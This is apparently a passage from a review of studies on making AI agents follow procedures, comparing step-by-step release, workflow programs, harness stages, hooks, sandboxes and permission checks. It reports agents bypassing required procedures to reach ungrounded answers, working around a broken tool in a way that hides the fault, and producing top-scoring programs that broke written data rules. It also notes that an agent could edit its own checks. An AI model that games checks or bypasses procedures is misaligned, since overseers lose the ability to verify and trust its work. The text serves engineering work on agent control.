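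### Releasing one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent the same business procedure. In one, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, software released one instruction at a time, waiting for the agent to report that it had finished before releasing the next.

The experiment included 15,475 trials in July and August 2026. It tested four models on procedures from 13 areas of work, such as patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. The agents called simulated tools and wrote no code.

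The researchers counted a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools they expected based on the procedure. They classed a correct answer from any other run as ungrounded. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct, while raw accuracy counts every correct answer. The table leaves out one area because its procedure branched too widely for this measure to work. Each pair of figures gives the result with the whole procedure in the prompt, then the result with one step given at a time.

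| Model | Adherence | Grounded accuracy | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76%, 95% | 61.0%, 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86%, 97% | 78.6%, 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92%, 99% | 84.8%, 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95%, 99% | 85.5%, 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. The problem had been worst in a procedure for checking business customers. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Kimi answered 71 cases correctly, but 34 of those answers were ungrounded. When it received one step at a time, it answered only 54 correctly, but all 54 were grounded, up from 37. A bank that has to prove it made the checks might prefer the step-by-step method, though a user who only needs the right answer might not.

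Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, a change that could be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing shortcuts with answers that followed the procedure. The larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy. Releasing steps separately also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model reprocessed the growing conversation at each step.

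The software controlled when the agent saw each instruction but relied on the agent to report that it had carried the instruction out, which may be why adherence did not reach 100%. The agents also received shorter instructions and some extra guidance, such as how to treat an empty tool result. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of hiding later steps.

### How much adherence the measure requires

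For each run, Schabert and Peters calculated:

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

C is the set of tools the agent called, and N is the set expected for the task. A coverage of 0.5 or more counted as adherence. If a procedure has four expected tools, an agent can call two of them in the wrong order with the wrong inputs, ignore the results, and still count as adherent.

The improvement in adherence held for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, but not when the researchers required every expected tool. By that standard, releasing one step at a time lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. For these two models, the results are evidence that agents bypassed the procedure less often, but not that they completed more of it.

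The stricter standard also has a problem, because the benchmark does not record which tools each task requires. For two branching procedures, the researchers inferred the expected tools from successful runs with the whole procedure in the prompt, which favours that method. Inferring them from successful step-by-step runs instead favoured the step-by-step method by a similar margin.

The rate at which agents in each area followed the most common sequence of tools rose for every model, but the increase was statistically significant only for DeepSeek and GLM. Each model attempted each task only once under each method, so this rate shows how similarly an agent handled different cases, not whether it would repeat its path on the same case.

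### Writing the whole workflow as a program

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the procedure into software. Its "blueprint" is a program in which people define the order of the steps, the loops and the conditions. The program calls the model at fixed points for a limited job, such as choosing a restaurant from a list, and can check the answer before continuing.

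The blueprint system was tested on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, so the task was again not coding. The plans had to meet users' requirements, such as a budget, and commonsense rules, such as not visiting a restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint system met every constraint in 35.56% of plans, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents using the same model.

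A basic ReAct agent that had the rule against repeating restaurants only in its prompt broke it 156 times, and ATLAS broke it 20 times. The blueprint had no violations because it removed restaurants already in the plan from the list before giving it to the model, so the model could not choose one again.

The overall comparison is less reliable. The paper's abstract reports 11 constraint violations for the blueprint and 275 for ATLAS, but these figures cover only commonsense rules. The blueprint violated users' explicit requirements more often, 336 times against 265 for ATLAS. The figure of 11 also conflicts with the paper's finding that about 46% of the blueprint's plans failed at least one commonsense rule, which would mean at least 455 violations in the stated 1,000 plans.

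The success rates may also come from different sets of tasks. The paper describes them as averages over three runs of 1,000 tasks, but no such average rounds to 35.56%. That figure matches 64 out of 180, and TravelPlanner has a separate validation set of 180 tasks. ATLAS's 18.00% is possible with 1,000 tasks but not with 180.

A smaller experiment is better evidence because every system received the same 100 tasks. Qiu and colleagues added all of the blueprint's rules to the other agents' prompts. With those rules, ATLAS scored 24.5 and ReAct 17.0, while the blueprint scored 37.2, so the gap isn't explained by the other agents lacking the rules. The blueprint also divided the work into smaller jobs, so enforcing the rules may not account for all of its advantage.

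### Variation left in the wording of plans

Even when software fixes the sequence of steps, runs can differ in the parts it doesn't control. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, August 2026) tested agents on two artificial, non-coding tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Software took each agent through four stages (load, validate, process and report), allowed one tool per stage, and checked each result before moving on.

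The table shows how many of 100 runs had a complete record identical to the most common one. In the last column, software also required the agent to write its plan in a fixed format.

| Task and model | Ordinary agent | Fixed sequence | Fixed sequence and plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
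| Clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The fixed sequence alone significantly improved one result and worsened two. Dhage traced the differences to the plan that the agent wrote before starting work. The agent might write "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, and the measure counted these as different even when the agent used the same tools and reached the same answer.

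With the required format, software rejected any plan that did not list the right stages and tools. It then recorded a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own text. Much of the improvement in the last column therefore comes from leaving wording out of the comparison and does not show that the agents' actions became far more predictable. Task success was already 97% to 100% without the format. The abstract reports perfect reproducibility in all four cases, but Qwen reached only 98% on the loan task because it twice failed to call a required tool.

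With this format, Qwen took 14% to 25% less time than the ordinary agents, and Gemma took 41% to 47% more, possibly because more of Gemma's plans had to be redone.

### The argument for keeping the sequence in code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a model should not control the order of work when people already know what that order should be. Their argument runs as follows:

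1. Some parts of a workflow have exact rules, such as "repeat this for every file" or "run the tests before committing". Others need judgement, such as summarising a document.
2. Ordinary code carries out exact rules as written, however long the task is.
3. When a model decides what to do next, it samples the decision from a range of possible outputs. It may therefore skip a step, repeat one or stop too early.
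4. The chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of decisions.
5. Better prompts, retries and stronger models make mistakes rarer but cannot guarantee that none occur.
6. When the structure of a task is known, a program should therefore control it and call the model only where the work needs judgement.

The arithmetic in the fourth premise is correct. Over 50 decisions, raising the accuracy of each from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of a run without mistakes from about 61% to 95%. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, and agents often recover from them, as they did in most of the successful Terminal-Bench runs. A strong model may be reliable enough for many jobs even though it offers no guarantee.

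In the shop example, a program could make sure that the agent sees all the code that uses the formatter:

```python
notes = []
for caller in find_callers("format_price"):
    notes.append(ask_model("Which unit does this code pass?", caller))
patch = ask_model("Repair the invoice.", notes)
run_all_tests(patch)
```

The loop would send the receipt code to the model before the model wrote a patch. This might prevent the local-fix trap, provided the search found every caller and the model understood what it read. The programmer would also have to realise in advance that the callers mattered.

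The main weakness of any fixed procedure is that software will carry out a bad one as reliably as a good one. In a pilot of Schabert and Peters' experiment, one customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Accuracy was 14 points lower when the agent received this procedure one step at a time than when the whole procedure was in the prompt. After they reversed the two checks, the loss was 4 points. The records of individual steps made the fault easy to find, and an automated tool revised the procedure in under a minute.

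A flexible agent can sometimes work around a fault. In a warehouse procedure that the researchers excluded from the main results, a broken barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the procedure step by step, but 57% with the whole procedure in its prompt, because it took the answer from the input data instead of using the tool. This workaround raised the score but hid the fault. Similarly, enforcing the reproduction step in bug fixing would make it harder for agents to escape faulty tests like those that trapped some agents in the plan study.

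Giving agents one step at a time can also keep them from looking ahead. When agents worked this way, average grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 points on one procedure for detecting referral fraud. Both tasks involved branching decisions, and Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to hiding the later steps. A program can control the sequence without hiding it, for example by including the full procedure in every prompt. Qi and colleagues' design gives each model call the context of the functions that led to it, but reduces completed work to summaries. If the summary of the receipt code omitted that it passes amounts in dollars, a later call could still write the wrong repair.

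Open-ended work is the hardest case for the argument, and Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be better at directing research or brainstorming with no known structure. For tasks such as searching code for security flaws, they suggest a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping conditions, while the model chooses each action. This limits the search but leaves the model to direct most of it. Debugging is similar, because a team may know that every patch needs testing but not know where the fault is.

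Their supporting result comes from OSWorld, a benchmark for controlling a computer through its screen. On three groups of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 86.8% of the time within 15 steps using their system, compared with 72.1% within 100 steps without their program. The 72.1% figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the two agents may have differed in more than whether the program or the model controlled the sequence. The result is also weak evidence about writing code.

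### Enforcing a single rule

A team can enforce one rule without turning the whole job into a program. For example, a hook can run a linter before every commit to check the code for style violations and common errors. Permission checks can stop an action before it happens.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) compared the controls available in October 2026. Claude Code can check individual actions through permission rules and hooks, and can run commands in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. Codex combines a sandbox with a policy on which actions need approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch and cannot approve or merge its own changes.

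In the shop example, a file-path check could reject every edit to the formatting module, regardless of what the model decided. It would not stop the agent from making a wrong fix elsewhere.

Most of the trials described so far tested tool use, planning or screen control. The systems for programming puzzles that fixed the order of repair steps did write code, but the researchers did not compare them with an agent given the same steps as advice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compares written and enforced limits more directly, using agents that edited a program that predicts flight delays.

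The main part of the study ran three agents on two models, 52 times for each combination. Written instructions specified which data each agent's program could learn from and how it could use the rest. Ten of the 312 finished programs broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Software enforced a separate limit of 18,000 seconds of processor time by refusing to start new Python processes and stopping any that went over. Two runs exceeded the limit, by at most 17 seconds. This suggests that the enforcement worked, but the study had no comparison group with only a written time limit, and many runs might have stayed within the limit anyway.

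The researchers also estimated that making three attempts, rejecting any finished program that broke the data rules, and keeping the best of the rest raised the median accuracy score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. For comparison, the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107. In more than 99.8% of cases, at least one of the three attempts followed the rules.

These data rules were harder to check automatically than a time limit or a file path. Software traced how each program used the data, but people had to read every case it flagged. They cleared seven, including a borderline one, so a hook that blocked every flagged case would have rejected acceptable work.

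Qiu and colleagues report an example from a live system for diagnosing server crashes. Copying a Java server's memory pauses the server, so their program blocks the copy while the server is still handling users' requests. Before this check was added, there were about six such incidents a quarter, and afterwards there were none. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and the task was diagnosis, not writing code.

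Mandl and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose how to do the task and checking the result before anyone can use it. In their example, a coding agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers. Software accepts the patch only if it passes the old and new tests, stays within the payments folder, adds no unapproved libraries and leaves the new tests unchanged. Two agents can write different patches that both meet these conditions. The agent must not be able to edit the checks, or it could change the standard its work has to meet.

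They have not tested whether this approach improves software in practice. The approach also depends on people anticipating what matters. If the requirement does not mention lowercase letters in account numbers, one patch might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass. Some tools now have a second model approve an agent's actions, but that model can give different answers to the same request.
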